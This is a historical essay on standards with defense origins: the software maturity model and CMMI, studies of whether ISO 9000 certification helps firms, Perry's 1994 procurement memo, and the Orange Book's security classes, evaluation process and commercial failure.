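To reach a level, an organization must meet the requirements of that level and every level below it. A team with excellent testers but no reliable way to plan a schedule therefore stays at level 1. Evaluators began with a questionnaire, then visited the developer to interview staff and review documents. Their rating described the organization's working habits and served as a prediction about its next project, which they could make without running the software.

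The institute offered two procedures. A government team could judge a contractor in a capability evaluation, or developers could examine their own work in a process assessment to find out what to fix. Developers didn't have to sell to the government to use the second procedure, which gave commercial firms a reason to adopt the model. Outsourcing companies, many of them in India, had another reason, because a level 5 rating was good advertising to customers on other continents who couldn't easily judge them. By the early 2000s, most of the organizations that reported appraisals to the institute were commercial.

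The institute replaced the model with a broader version, CMMI, in the early 2000s. ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, has owned CMMI since 2016. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, CMMC, has a similar name.

### Do certified firms do better?

Certified firms tend to outperform others, but Graydon and Holloway's doubt about safety standards applies here too, because well-run companies can more easily pass and pay for an audit. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by comparing each certified firm with a similar uncertified one.

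*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compares companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) follows publicly traded American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. After firms decided to seek certification, their financial performance improved significantly compared with firms of similar size or profitability in the same industry. The size and timing of the improvement depended on how the researchers chose the comparison firms, so no single figure summarizes it well.

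Matching can't remove every difference between companies. Two companies may have the same size, industry and past profits, while only one has an ambitious new manager who both seeks the certificate and raises sales. Even if certification did cause the growth, it may have done so by reassuring customers rather than by improving products. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) studied American manufacturing plants over 11 years. Certified plants grew faster, but better operations did not seem to explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This is decent evidence that the certificate was valuable to the firms holding it, but much weaker evidence that their products improved.

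The most impressive results for the maturity model come from the study with the weakest design. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb et al., 1994) reports data from 13 organizations. The median gain in productivity was 35 percent a year, defects reported after release fell by a median of 39 percent a year, and each dollar spent returned about five. But each median came from only a handful of organizations, all of which were already trying to improve, and there was no comparison group. The study also came from the Software Engineering Institute, which developed the model.

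Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, later compared 30 products from one large information technology firm, which avoided comparing good firms with bad ones. Higher maturity was associated with higher quality, which saved more work than the extra procedures added. On net, a 1 percent rise in maturity was associated with a fall of about 0.3 percent in development time and 0.2 percent in effort. These effects are much more modest, and other improvements at the firm over the same period could explain part of them.

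Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, analyzed 7,545 defects at a major software firm. Severe defects were less likely at higher levels of process maturity, especially in large or complex systems. The benefit was smaller when requirements were unclear or incomplete, which fits Graydon and Holloway's worry that developers can follow a disciplined process and still build the wrong thing. The study covers only one company, but it is probably the best evidence that a process standard with defense origins improved products.

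### Perry's order

While ISO 9000 was spreading, the Pentagon was trying to write fewer standards. In 1989 an assistant secretary of defense had already decided to adopt ISO 9001, 9002 and 9003 and to add military supplements where they fell short. According to Beckerdite, the commercial reason was that defense budgets were falling and American contractors, who were looking for customers in Europe, didn't want to run one quality system for the Pentagon and another for everyone else. So a civilian market was now influencing the Pentagon through a standard that was partly based on the Pentagon's own.

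Defense Secretary William Perry made the preference general on June 29, 1994, with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994). He aimed to give the military access to the latest commercial technology and let companies make civilian and military goods in the same plants at lower cost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he argued that military specifications had isolated defense firms from the rest of American business and left weapons with older technology than new commercial products had.

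The memo told buyers to start with a performance specification, which states what an item must do and leaves the design to the supplier. If that wasn't practical, they were to cite a civilian standard. A military specification or standard was the last resort and needed a waiver. The memo made exceptions for naval nuclear propulsion and reorders of items already in the inventory. Program managers could use the military's management and manufacturing standards only as guidance, and officials had about two years to cancel, convert, transfer or justify them.

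There was good reason to doubt that the order would work. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report from Congress's audit agency, found that the Department of Defense had tried for more than 20 years to rely less on military standards, with only modest success. Existing contracts were a particular obstacle because a single factory could be running several government-mandated systems for the same purpose. In a later memo, the department ordered changes to all of a facility's contracts at once. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that McDonnell Douglas alone held 4,400 defense contracts, and that companies' transition costs, which the Pentagon would not cover, would in many cases cancel out the short-term savings. The department later counted at least 140 facilities that had moved to ISO 9000.

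The Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3), Military Specification* (1995) made MIL-Q-9858A inactive for new designs and announced its cancellation for October 1996. The amendment also made clear that the department did not require contractors using ISO standards to get certified. Civilian firms kept using and certifying to ISO 9001 after the military specification it grew out of was gone, so this precedent meets the test of lasting use more clearly than MIL-STD-882 does.

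The Pentagon came mainly to use standards issued by other bodies and to help write them. Defense officials and industry representatives had already served together on the American task force that proposed improvements to ISO 9000. The military now adds its own requirements to civilian standards. NATO's 2016 quality standard for design and production includes the applicable requirements of ISO 9001, according to Scrimshire's *Doing business with the MoD and NATO countries*.

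### Why these standards spread

One reason was that compliance was easy to check. An ISO 9001 auditor reads procedures, samples records and asks employees what they do, which takes much less work than testing every product. The same auditor can assess both foundries and software companies.

That is possible because the requirements barely mention technology. Beckerdite noticed that the ISO texts repeatedly use "as appropriate", whereas American military specifications tried to list every situation. By 1998 more than 96 countries had adopted the ISO standards, and manufacturers, service firms and software firms were all using them. The maturity model applies only to software, but it doesn't depend on any particular programming language or type of program.

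Other large buyers had the same problem as the Pentagon. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, nuclear companies in the 1980s had to audit their own suppliers because few had certificates, and quality staff spent most of their time auditing or being audited. A certificate that many customers accepted could replace a lot of these audits. Certification then spread down the supply chain as certified companies increasingly bought from suppliers with quality systems of their own.

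Finally, organizations outside the military took over the standards. This probably helped them spread a great deal, since a British kettle maker or an Indian software company had little reason to follow a Pentagon document but could easily accept one from a national standards body or a university institute. MIL-STD-882 is about as technology-neutral as these standards, but the Pentagon still writes it, and it has spread less. The comparison is rough, because hazard analysis also takes more engineering skill than a quality audit.

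Giving up ownership had drawbacks for the Pentagon. The ISO committee wanted a text that every industry and country could use, so it resisted special additions. Government access to a supplier's data and controls, which MIL-Q-9858A had guaranteed, is also missing from AS9100, the aerospace industry's quality standard. Because nobody can repair a satellite in orbit, the Air Force's space procurement center has had to ask for this access separately.

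## What the Orange Book required and how products were evaluated

ISO 9001 auditors and the maturity model's evaluators judge how a supplier works. With the Orange Book, the Defense Department tried to grade the products themselves, because good practices at the supplier couldn't solve the problem it faced. By the late 1960s, many people could use one computer at the same time, and in the military those users often held different security clearances.

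### Secrets on a shared computer

When computers ran one batch of jobs after another, an agency could protect classified data by keeping the machine in a locked vault. Multiuser systems made protecting the data much harder. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives two Air Force examples from around 1970. The Military Airlift Command mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted staff without clearances to keep using its mainframes while classified mission data was on them. A Pentagon data center wanted programmers cleared only for Secret to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

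The operating systems of the time couldn't keep such users apart. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls training at a California defense contractor in 1965, where he and some colleagues wrote a small program that took over the operating system and rearranged other users' programs to make room for their own. They only wanted to finish their work sooner. In the 1970s, "tiger teams", which attacked systems with the owner's permission, always seemed to break in. Vendors patched the holes these teams found, but the patches generally opened new ones.

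Two expert groups studied the problem for the department. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported in February 1970 that existing technology could not secure classified data on a system that also served uncleared users. The department classified the report, so few people outside the national security community read it. In 1972 a panel led by James Anderson and Ted Glaser proposed a research program and estimated that the lack of secure shared systems was costing $100 million a year. The panel expected the government to finish the research, publish a request for proposals and choose among suppliers who could build what it specified. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report did not discuss the commercial computer industry, for which the government was only one customer.

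The research went slowly. Project Guardian, the most ambitious effort, was meant to rebuild an operating system called Multics around a small security core. It never got its full funding because some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and it collapsed in 1976. By the late 1970s ARPA, the department's research agency, was paying for at least four other secure systems. Government contractors were building them, but most of these contractors had no commercial product line to put them in.

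The Pentagon then changed its strategy. Steve Walker, who had managed ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and pushed for published criteria that commercial vendors could build to and the government could use to grade their products. Lipner couldn't establish exactly where the idea came from. Schaefer, who became chief scientist of the center that did the grading, says the strategy changed because the department's special-purpose systems were getting expensive to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the people who understood the software moved on. Vendors also objected less to grading than to building to government specifications. In 1981 the department set up its Computer Security Center, later the National Computer Security Center, inside the National Security Agency.

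### From reference monitor to trusted computing base

The Anderson panel's main technical idea was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between users' programs and the data. When a program asks to open a file, the monitor compares the user's permissions with the rules for that file and allows or refuses the request. The panel set three conditions for the mechanism that does this:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
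- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely.

The last condition makes the other two believable, because nobody can verify that a huge program has no way around its own checks.

A security kernel is the hardware and software that puts this idea into practice. Many researchers claimed that if trustworthy people wrote the kernel, an enemy could write the rest of the operating system without making it insecure. In practice the kernel was hard to keep small. A scheduler, for example, decides whose program runs next, so it has to handle the programs of users at every clearance level. A bad scheduler could leak information between levels even if it had no other role in security. Moving the scheduler outside the kernel slowed the machine down without reducing that risk.

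The researchers therefore adopted a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the parts of a system that its security depends on. They also began to call systems "trusted" instead of "secure". Schaefer thinks the new term was vague and led people to drop the requirement that the mechanism be simple. The Orange Book restored that requirement only in its top two classes.

### What a Secret process may read and write

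The Orange Book took its rules for classified data from a mathematical model that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published at MITRE in 1973. Each running program (a process) and each file has a label made up of a level, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and a possibly empty set of categories, such as nuclear or cryptographic information. A process can't have a higher label than the clearance of the user it runs for.

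Suppose a process has level *c* and category set *K*, and a file has level *c′* and category set *K′*. The conditions for class B1, in the edition that the Department of Defense (1985) made a military standard, are:

- The process may read the file only if *c* ≥ *c′* and *K* includes every category in *K′*.
- The process may write to the file only if *c* ≤ *c′* and *K′* includes every category in *K*.

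People often shorten these to "no read up" and "no write down". For a process labeled Secret with the category Nuclear, they work out as follows (the files are invented):

| File | Label | Read? | Write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria menu | Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Travel budget | Secret | Yes | No |
| Reactor report | Secret, Nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Code manual | Secret, Cryptographic | No | No |
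| Warhead plan | Top Secret, Nuclear | No | Yes |

The process can't write to the travel budget, even though both are Secret, because people without access to nuclear information may read that file.

The ban on reading up was already familiar from paper documents. The ban on writing down deals with a danger that paper doesn't have, a program that secretly copies data for someone else. Suppose Ana has a Secret clearance and Ben has none. Ben writes a useful text editor and hides code in it that copies whatever the user opens into a file of his own. Ana opens a Secret report in it. If the system has only discretionary controls, which let users decide who may use their files, the theft succeeds, because the editor runs with Ana's permissions and so can read her report, and Ben has given her permission to write to his file.

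With mandatory controls, the editor runs at Secret when Ana uses it. Ben can read only Unclassified files, and the system won't let a Secret process write to those. The editor can write the copied data to a Secret file, but Ben can't open it. This protection works even if nobody finds the malicious code and Ana isn't careful.

This protection has gaps. If Ben also has a Secret clearance, both files can be Secret and only the discretionary controls separate them, so his trick works again. Schaefer points out that no product, however high its grade, could prevent this. The rules also do very little to protect the accuracy of data, because they are designed to prevent disclosure. A Secret process can write to the warhead plan even though it can't read it, and so might ruin it.

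Another gap is the covert channel, a way of signaling through something that isn't meant to carry data. The hidden code could fill the disk to signal a one and free some space to signal a zero. Ben's own program would try to save a file every second and note whether the disk was full. It could slowly reconstruct the report this way without ever opening anything secret. The Orange Book addressed such channels only at class B2 and above.

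Strict rules could also interfere with ordinary work. Some programs have to move information between levels, for instance when an official declassifies a document, so designers exempted certain "trusted" programs from the ban on writing down. ADEPT-50, a military system of the late 1960s that used a related rule, gave a new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session. Schaefer spent much of 1967 and 1968 traveling to the Pentagon to help ADEPT-50 users, who kept creating files they couldn't open again.

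### The classes

In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed seven levels of protection, with mandatory controls required at every level above the lowest that products could earn. The drafters then added two classes without mandatory controls, because most commercial products had none. MITRE's Anne-Marie Claybrook suggested dropping the ranked levels and letting developers pick the requirements that suited each application. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, prevailed with the argument that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing security designs, so they needed a short, strictly ordered scale.

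The first public draft came out in May 1982, and the Center planned to publish the final version that October. The Center received enough comments to fill its file drawers, and publication slipped to August 15, 1983. The first edition, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), was meant to give users a way to measure how far they could trust a system, tell manufacturers what to build, and give buyers requirements they could put into contracts. In December 1985, a lightly revised edition became mandatory across the department for evaluating systems that handled classified and other sensitive data.

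Each class includes everything required by the classes below it. The table separates the features each class adds from the added assurance that those features work. It draws on Sandhu's teaching slides, titled *The Orange Book*, and on the official class summaries reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991).

| Class | Main features added | Main assurance added |
|---|---|---|
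| D, Minimal Protection | None | None; for products that fail evaluation |
| C1, Discretionary Security Protection | Logins and passwords; users control the sharing of their files | Trusted computing base protected from tampering; tests for obvious ways around the controls |
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Access control down to one person; a log of each user's actions; no leftover data in reused storage | Tests for obvious flaws in the protection of the log and other resources |
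| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Labels on data and printouts; mandatory access control | A statement of the security policy; expert analysis of design and code; repair of every flaw found |
| B2, Structured Protection | Mandatory control over every process, file and device; a way to be sure that a login screen is genuine | A formal policy model; modular design; a search for covert storage channels; strict control of changes |
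| B3, Security Domains | Lists that bar named people from a file; alarms for security events | A trusted computing base simple enough to analyze; a search for timing channels; safe recovery after a crash |
| A1, Verified Design | None | A formal design specification that matches the policy model; formal analysis of covert channels; secure delivery |

Most of the features are in place by B2, and A1 adds only evidence. In his "unofficial view" of the classes, Sandhu calls B3 "Failed A1". By his rough account, vendors could reach C1 or C2 with simple additions to an existing system, B1 would break some of the customer's applications, B2 would break many, and A1 meant designing a new system from scratch.

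The Center's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" because they expected vendors to start there and move up to the higher classes. In the first draft, a B1 system had to have labels but didn't have to stop a program from writing classified data to a less classified file. The drafters later put back the ban on such writes so that software written for B1 would also run on the higher classes. Customers would find this rule the hardest to live with.

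Sandhu objects mainly that the scale combines features and assurance in one ranking. KVM/370, a research system built on IBM software, illustrates the problem. Schaefer writes that it satisfied the architecture and formal verification requirements for A1, and the first draft had named it as a candidate for that class. It divided one computer into several simulated ones, but its kernel couldn't identify which of the people sharing a simulated computer had opened a file. It therefore failed the C1 and C2 requirements on individual users and would have received a D. The National Research Council also objected that vendors got no credit for security beyond the literal requirements. Schell was probably right about what procurement officers could use, but his scale poorly described products that were strong in unusual ways.

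A grade also didn't authorize anyone to use the product for classified work. An official still had to approve each installation after considering the evaluation report, the setting, the users and the data.

### From application to the Evaluated Products List

The Center didn't charge vendors for evaluations. By the early 1990s, the process had four phases:

1. In a preliminary review, two or three evaluators visited the vendor and judged whether the planned product could reach the grade it was aiming for. The Center then accepted it, rejected it or suggested changes.
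2. While the vendor designed and built the product, three to five evaluators explained how they would apply the criteria to particular design choices.
3. Once the design was stable, the vendor trained a team of five to eight evaluators in how the product worked inside. They read the documentation and wrote an assessment of 100 to 200 pages, which a board of senior experts questioned.
4. After a public announcement, the team ran the vendor's tests and some of its own. For B2 and above, it also read the code and worked out ways to break in. If the board was satisfied, the Center awarded the grade, published a report and put the product on its Evaluated Products List.

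The National Computer Security Center also had a questionnaire for vendors with 15 sections, on subjects such as hardware architecture, passwords, audit logs, mathematical modeling and testing. The Orange Book itself required fairly little documentation at the lower classes. For C2 it required a user's guide to the security features, a manual for the administrator, test records, and a description of the vendor's "philosophy of protection" and of how the main modules connected. By the mid-1980s, however, evaluators were demanding much fuller design documents even for C2 and B1. They argued, reasonably, that they couldn't otherwise understand the product well enough to grade it. According to Lipner, vendors responded by hiring staff or contractors to write documents for the evaluators that the vendors' own engineers didn't use.

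Experienced evaluators were scarce. Few Americans had worked in computer security for long, and most of them wanted to build systems rather than check other people's. The Center and its contractors hired recent computer science graduates, and vendors complained that the evaluators knew less than the developers whose work they judged. The Center had hoped that its teams would suggest fixes when they found problems, but they rarely did, partly because officials worried that their advice might look like contractual direction to the vendor.

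### The RACF surprise

IBM was among the first vendors to find that the evaluators read the criteria differently. Its Resource Access Control Facility (RACF) added passwords and access rules to the company's main operating system for mainframes. The first draft of the Orange Book named RACF as an example of a C2 product, but the drafters removed all such examples from later versions. RACF completed its evaluation in 1984 with a C1 and was the only product ever to receive that grade.

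The two insiders disagree about the reason. Lipner says discussions at the time focused on object reuse, the C2 requirement that a new file contain no data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought clearing the storage would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the C1 certificate, says the problem was the audit log, which IBM let customers turn off to improve performance.

Lipner's explanation seems more likely. The Orange Book requires a C2 system to be able to keep a log, but it also requires that administrators be able to choose which events to record, so an adjustable log doesn't obviously break the rule. ACF2, a competing product that did clear reused storage, received its C2 rating at about the same time. But Lipner found no document that settles the question, and RACF may have failed on both points. Under either explanation, IBM decided its customers would prefer a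 faster machine to the higher grade.

### Interpretations

RACF's problem with object reuse should at least have been clear from the text of the criteria. Other disputes arose because the criteria used a vocabulary from a decade of research that the people applying them often didn't share. For example, C2 requires control over access to "named objects (e.g. files and programs)". Vendors and evaluators argued over whether a channel through which two running programs exchange messages is a named object. They also argued over how far logins and audit logs should apply to machine-room operators, who could pick up the printouts anyway.

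From 1985, evaluators debated how to interpret the Orange Book on an electronic forum, which collected more than 2,500 entries by 2000. A 1988 entry quoted by Lipner defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors couldn't design a product around a definition that depended on evaluators' opinions. One former vendor employee told Lipner that evaluators insisted on internal protection for a computer used only for administration, although no untrusted user or program could reach it. The employee believed that evaluators made up interpretations to cover products that didn't work as they expected.

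At first the Center asked the people who had written the Orange Book what they meant, but they often disagreed. It then began to record its decisions as formal interpretations, which bound later evaluations much like case law. A proposed interpretation went through several rounds of review and comment, which according to Schaefer took weeks to years. In the meantime the evaluators couldn't give the vendor reliable advice, even if the answer would determine the product's whole architecture. Interpretations were supposed to clarify requirements but tended to add new ones. People at the Center called this "criteria creep", and it affected products already under evaluation.

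The caution was partly justified. Competing vendors would have objected if two teams had graded the same feature differently, and Schaefer acknowledges that the evaluations of Multics and of SCOMP, a Honeywell system aiming for A1, found real technical faults that the vendors then corrected. But he also describes decisions held up for months until nearly everyone agreed on questions he considers absurd. In at least two cases, one at B2 and one at A1, he pressed the Center's senior managers to end a stalemate. Amending the text might have been quicker than interpreting it, but the Center's leaders refused to reopen it after August 1983 because they wanted the armed services to accept it as a standard. Schaefer ended up defending criteria he knew were flawed.

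By the time a product got its grade, customers were often buying a version several releases newer. The Center responded with a ratings maintenance program, in which the vendor's trained analysts reviewed each change and defended it before the expert board. The program covered products up to B1, and evaluators couldn't agree on how to make it work for the higher classes.

The costs are poorly documented. Lipner and Schaefer both describe them as heavy, but neither gives a dollar figure. Evaluation was free, so vendors' costs came from extra engineering, documents, staff to deal with the evaluators, and sales lost while they waited. Designing and building a trusted product probably cost at least ten times as much as evaluating it. Schaefer adds that some vendors abandoned products because the hardware became obsolete before the evaluation ended.

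### 76 evaluations and "C2 by '92"

Lipner's table of completed evaluations runs from 1984 to 1998, shortly before the Common Criteria took over. It lists 76 evaluations. The breakdown below combines the table with his separate count for the period up to 1990:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
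| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

There were fewer than 76 different products, because vendors put successive versions of some through evaluation. The total of 76 also includes a few databases and network components.

The drafters had expected vendors to pass through C2 quickly, add mandatory controls, and then compete in the higher classes, where the Center thought the interesting work was. After seven years, only three products had reached B2 or above: Multics, SCOMP and a secure local network. In 1987 a government committee on telecommunications and information systems security issued a policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The Center, which had meanwhile lowered its goal, promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". The aim was to create enough government demand that vendors would fill the list with C2 products, even though these had no mandatory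 controls.

Lipner thinks the policy worked, at least in making evaluations much more common. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2, and government customers soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that hadn't been evaluated. The numbers partly support him, but the growth came late. Vendors had completed only 30 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1992, and the busiest years were 1994, with 17, and 1995, with 11. Slow evaluations could explain the delay.

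The policy is a weaker explanation for the increase at B1, which was larger than the increase at C2. A B1 product also satisfied a C2 requirement, but a vendor that wanted only to meet the policy had no reason to add labels and mandatory controls. Repeat evaluations inflate the B1 figure in particular, so interest in mandatory controls probably grew less than the table suggests. Repeat evaluations also inflate the figures for the higher classes. SCOMP went through several more evaluations in the 1990s and a secure version of the Xenix operating system went through two, but after the change of emphasis no vendor started a new system aimed at B2 or above.

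## Why the Orange Book largely failed

The Orange Book's drafters hoped that large commercial vendors would compete to build systems for its highest classes. Digital Equipment, a major American computer maker, nearly finished one but gave up in 1990. Its reasons overlap with most of the explanations since offered for the Orange Book's failure. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) tells the story, drawing on interviews with people who were there.

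### Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel

Digital conceived the project in 1981 as a security kernel for its VAX computers and aimed for an A1 rating. A feasibility study supported the project the next year, and a research prototype was running by 1984. Full testing at customers' sites didn't begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, which is a lot for a mechanism that was supposed to be small enough to analyze completely. Its formal top-level specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but the team never finished it. The team was still confident that the kernel could earn an A1, and the field test went very well.

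Lipner, the manager responsible at Digital, cancelled it anyway. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small for the product to be profitable. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. But the VAX model that the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and it was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the local networking technology, and potential users complained. The product also let many people share one computer, but customers had largely moved to workstations, powerful desktop machines for one person. Digital had plans to address these problems but wasn't convinced that sales would ever cover the cost of the work.

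Export controls made the market smaller still. The State Department restricted foreign sales of B3 and A1 operating systems so tightly that Digital would probably have lost many orders, even from close NATO allies. The government didn't want adversaries to examine the systems in detail, and adversaries with secure computers are harder to spy on. But the controls restricted sales of the same products that another part of the government was urging vendors to build.

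### A small market and reluctant buyers

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. This needs some qualification, because the US military had been the world's most important single customer for computers since the 1940s, and by the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million of them. But probably few of those machines had to keep secrets from some of their own users, and a vendor's development costs were much the same however many copies it sold. If a security kernel costs an extra $30 million to develop (an invented figure), that adds $1,000 to the price of each machine when the vendor sells 30,000, and $1 million when it sells 30.

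Thirty is close to the real number for SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1. Other systems built for the higher classes did little better:

| System | Class | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SCOMP (Honeywell) | A1 | The original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even |
| Secure Xenix (IBM) | B2 | IBM gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to market it |
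| VAX security kernel (Digital) | Aimed at A1 | Digital cancelled it after the field test |
| Blacker (System Development Corporation) | A1 | The developers built it specifically to secure the Defense Data Network |
| LOCK (Secure Computing Corporation) | Designed to exceed A1 | The developers deployed a couple dozen systems in military command centers |

Steve Walker, who had earlier persuaded the Pentagon to evaluate commercial products, owned the company that received Secure Xenix. The figure for LOCK comes from Cryptosmith's web page *LOCK*, whose writer worked on the project and calls it "modestly successful".

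Vendors were much more willing to accept the C2 policy because the additions it required were fairly simple and their other customers could use them too. The government's purchasing power was apparently enough to get a fairly cheap change to a standard product, but it couldn't get vendors to redesign an operating system for a minority of buyers.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle for products seeking the highest ratings. These products took so long to develop and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Buyers were tempted by cheaper, newer and less secure alternatives, and the lost sales further raised the price of each secure system. One interviewee recalled requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, which officials then waived or weakened. When Honeywell planned a new version of SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated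 that an A1 rating would make at most 5 percent more of the market available than a B3 rating. The company dropped further formal verification and aimed for B3.

Schaefer recalls that the Air Force once wanted to require a B2 system or its equivalent when Multics was the only B2 product on the list. The procurement officer refused because no other vendor could have complied in time, which made the requirement anticompetitive. A vendor that reached a class first could therefore find that buyers weren't allowed to require it. Other buyers asked for too much. Many contracts specified A1 for computers whose users were all cleared for almost everything on them, where B1 would have been enough. At least one required A2, a class that the drafters had deleted because nobody could yet build to it. Schaefer and his colleagues had to persuade such customers to lower their requirements. They failed to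 persuade the Center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the Evaluated Products List.

When the Center was trying to make the Orange Book a Defense Department standard, more than one agency asked for it to be optional, arguing that nobody had validated a threat to computer security. But parts of the military did buy very secure systems, such as Blacker and LOCK, when they had a specific use for them.

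Saying that the market was small is much the same as saying that agencies were reluctant to buy, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If few agencies needed A1 systems, the Pentagon could have done little. If agencies needed them but bought something cheaper, a firm commitment to buy, say, 500 machines might have changed Digital's decision. Neither Lipner nor MacKenzie and Pottinger mention such a commitment, so it's hard to know how much it would have helped.

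### Secrecy and integrity

The drafters assumed that businesses would want mandatory controls too. Lipner himself wrote a paper in 1982 on using them in commercial applications. He says it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers did not need the controls and would not use them.

Banks and other financial companies cared most about integrity, which means preventing unauthorized changes to data, while the military cared most about preventing disclosure. David Clark and David Wilson made the best-known version of this argument in 1987. They held that businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error, and that they do so with methods much older than computers. Staff may change the accounts only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, and no single employee controls every step of a transaction.

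MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that the Orange Book's A and B classes were largely irrelevant outside defense. Companies had no equivalent of the military's system of clearances and classifications, and the Orange Book's rules for labels didn't prevent some kinds of fraud. For example, the rules would let a clerk enter an invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist and then approve the payment, because the invoice and the payment record have the same label and the clerk may read and write both. Requiring a second employee to approve each payment would stop the fraud, unless the two employees were working together, and wouldn't require clearances. Civilian buyers wanted features like those in the C classes and weren't very concerned about the low assurance that came with them.

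The criteria might have been different if another agency had run the Center. In 1980 Walker proposed a federal computer security center at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, partly funded by the Department of Commerce. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, told him he would go to the President to stop it, then offered to support a center inside his own agency. A civilian center would presumably have heard more from banks, but most of the research available to it would still have been about military secrecy. The Center later tried to serve civilian agencies and business, which is partly why "National" was added to its name. Civil libertarians objected to a larger role for the National Security Agency, and Congress forced the agency to abandon the more controversial parts of the plan.

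Mandatory controls also caused trouble for the military, so the usual contrast between military and commercial needs probably overstates how well they suited military users. According to informal reports, they worked well at the Pentagon data center. But the Naval Research Laboratory tried out a military message system based on the Bell-LaPadula model, and Lipner reports that it was almost unusable. People who send and receive email at several classification levels constantly need to do things that the model's rules forbid. Exempting trusted programs from those rules made such systems usable but weakened the argument that the model kept them secure.

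John McLean, a researcher at the same laboratory, attacked the model itself in 1985. He described an imaginary "System Z" that responds to any request by giving every user and file the lowest label, after which anyone can read anything. McLean claimed that the model's basic security theorem could be proved for this system, even though it isn't secure. People disagree about whether this refutes the model, since its defenders can reply that nobody would let labels change like that. Lipner thinks the Center's leaders came to accept the practical limits of mandatory controls, and that this probably contributed to their shift toward C2.

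### Slow evaluations and new machines

Schaefer puts much of the blame on evaluation, a slow and unpredictable process that in his view drove vendors away. Blacker's developers began work in 1984 and received their A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency had guessed that the core of a properly designed secure system would cost no more than about 10 percent extra. He was thinking of the design, and nobody yet knew how much work evaluation would take.

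The Center's rules on formal verification tools added to the delay. An A1 rating required the use of one of three sets of automated tools that the Center had approved. Honeywell's team found the tools slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, so they did a lot of tedious analysis by hand. The Center also had the tools' developers convert them to run on Multics, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Approved tools also became subject to export controls.

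Slow evaluation can't be the main explanation, though. C2 and B1 products went through the same Center, and evaluations in those classes increased in the 1990s. Vendors seem to have tolerated the process when they expected the product to sell. At Digital, five years passed between the working prototype and the full field test, but development seems to have caused most of that delay. Slow evaluation probably hurt A1 and B2 products most, since they already had long development times and few customers.

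Delays did more harm as computing changed. The Orange Book assumed that many people shared one computer, but by 1990 many had their own, and the standard became a poor fit. For example, most buyers wanted to connect their computers to others, but as of summer 1996, the C2 rating for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business, applied only to a standalone machine with its floppy disk drives disabled.

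Networks also posed a theoretical problem. The Bell-LaPadula model has rules for active subjects, such as programs, and passive objects, such as files, but it isn't always clear which parts of a network are which. Blacker's developers repeatedly had to go back to first principles to decide. The Center published a separate volume on applying the Orange Book to networks, against the advice of Schaefer and several others, who argued that engineers knew far less about building secure networks than secure operating systems.

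New machines don't explain why high-security products sold so badly from the beginning. IBM built Secure Xenix for the personal computer in the mid-1980s, so it had the right hardware, but IBM still gave it away. Cheap computers may also have hurt sales by making shared machines less necessary. An agency that could put a Secret computer and an Unclassified one on the same desk had less reason to pay for a system that could safely hold both kinds of data.

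### Rival schemes abroad

The Center evaluated products only from American vendors. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, France and Britain set up similar organizations and wrote their own criteria. Many countries eventually agreed on a common set, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). A vendor that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic then had to pay for the work of two evaluations.

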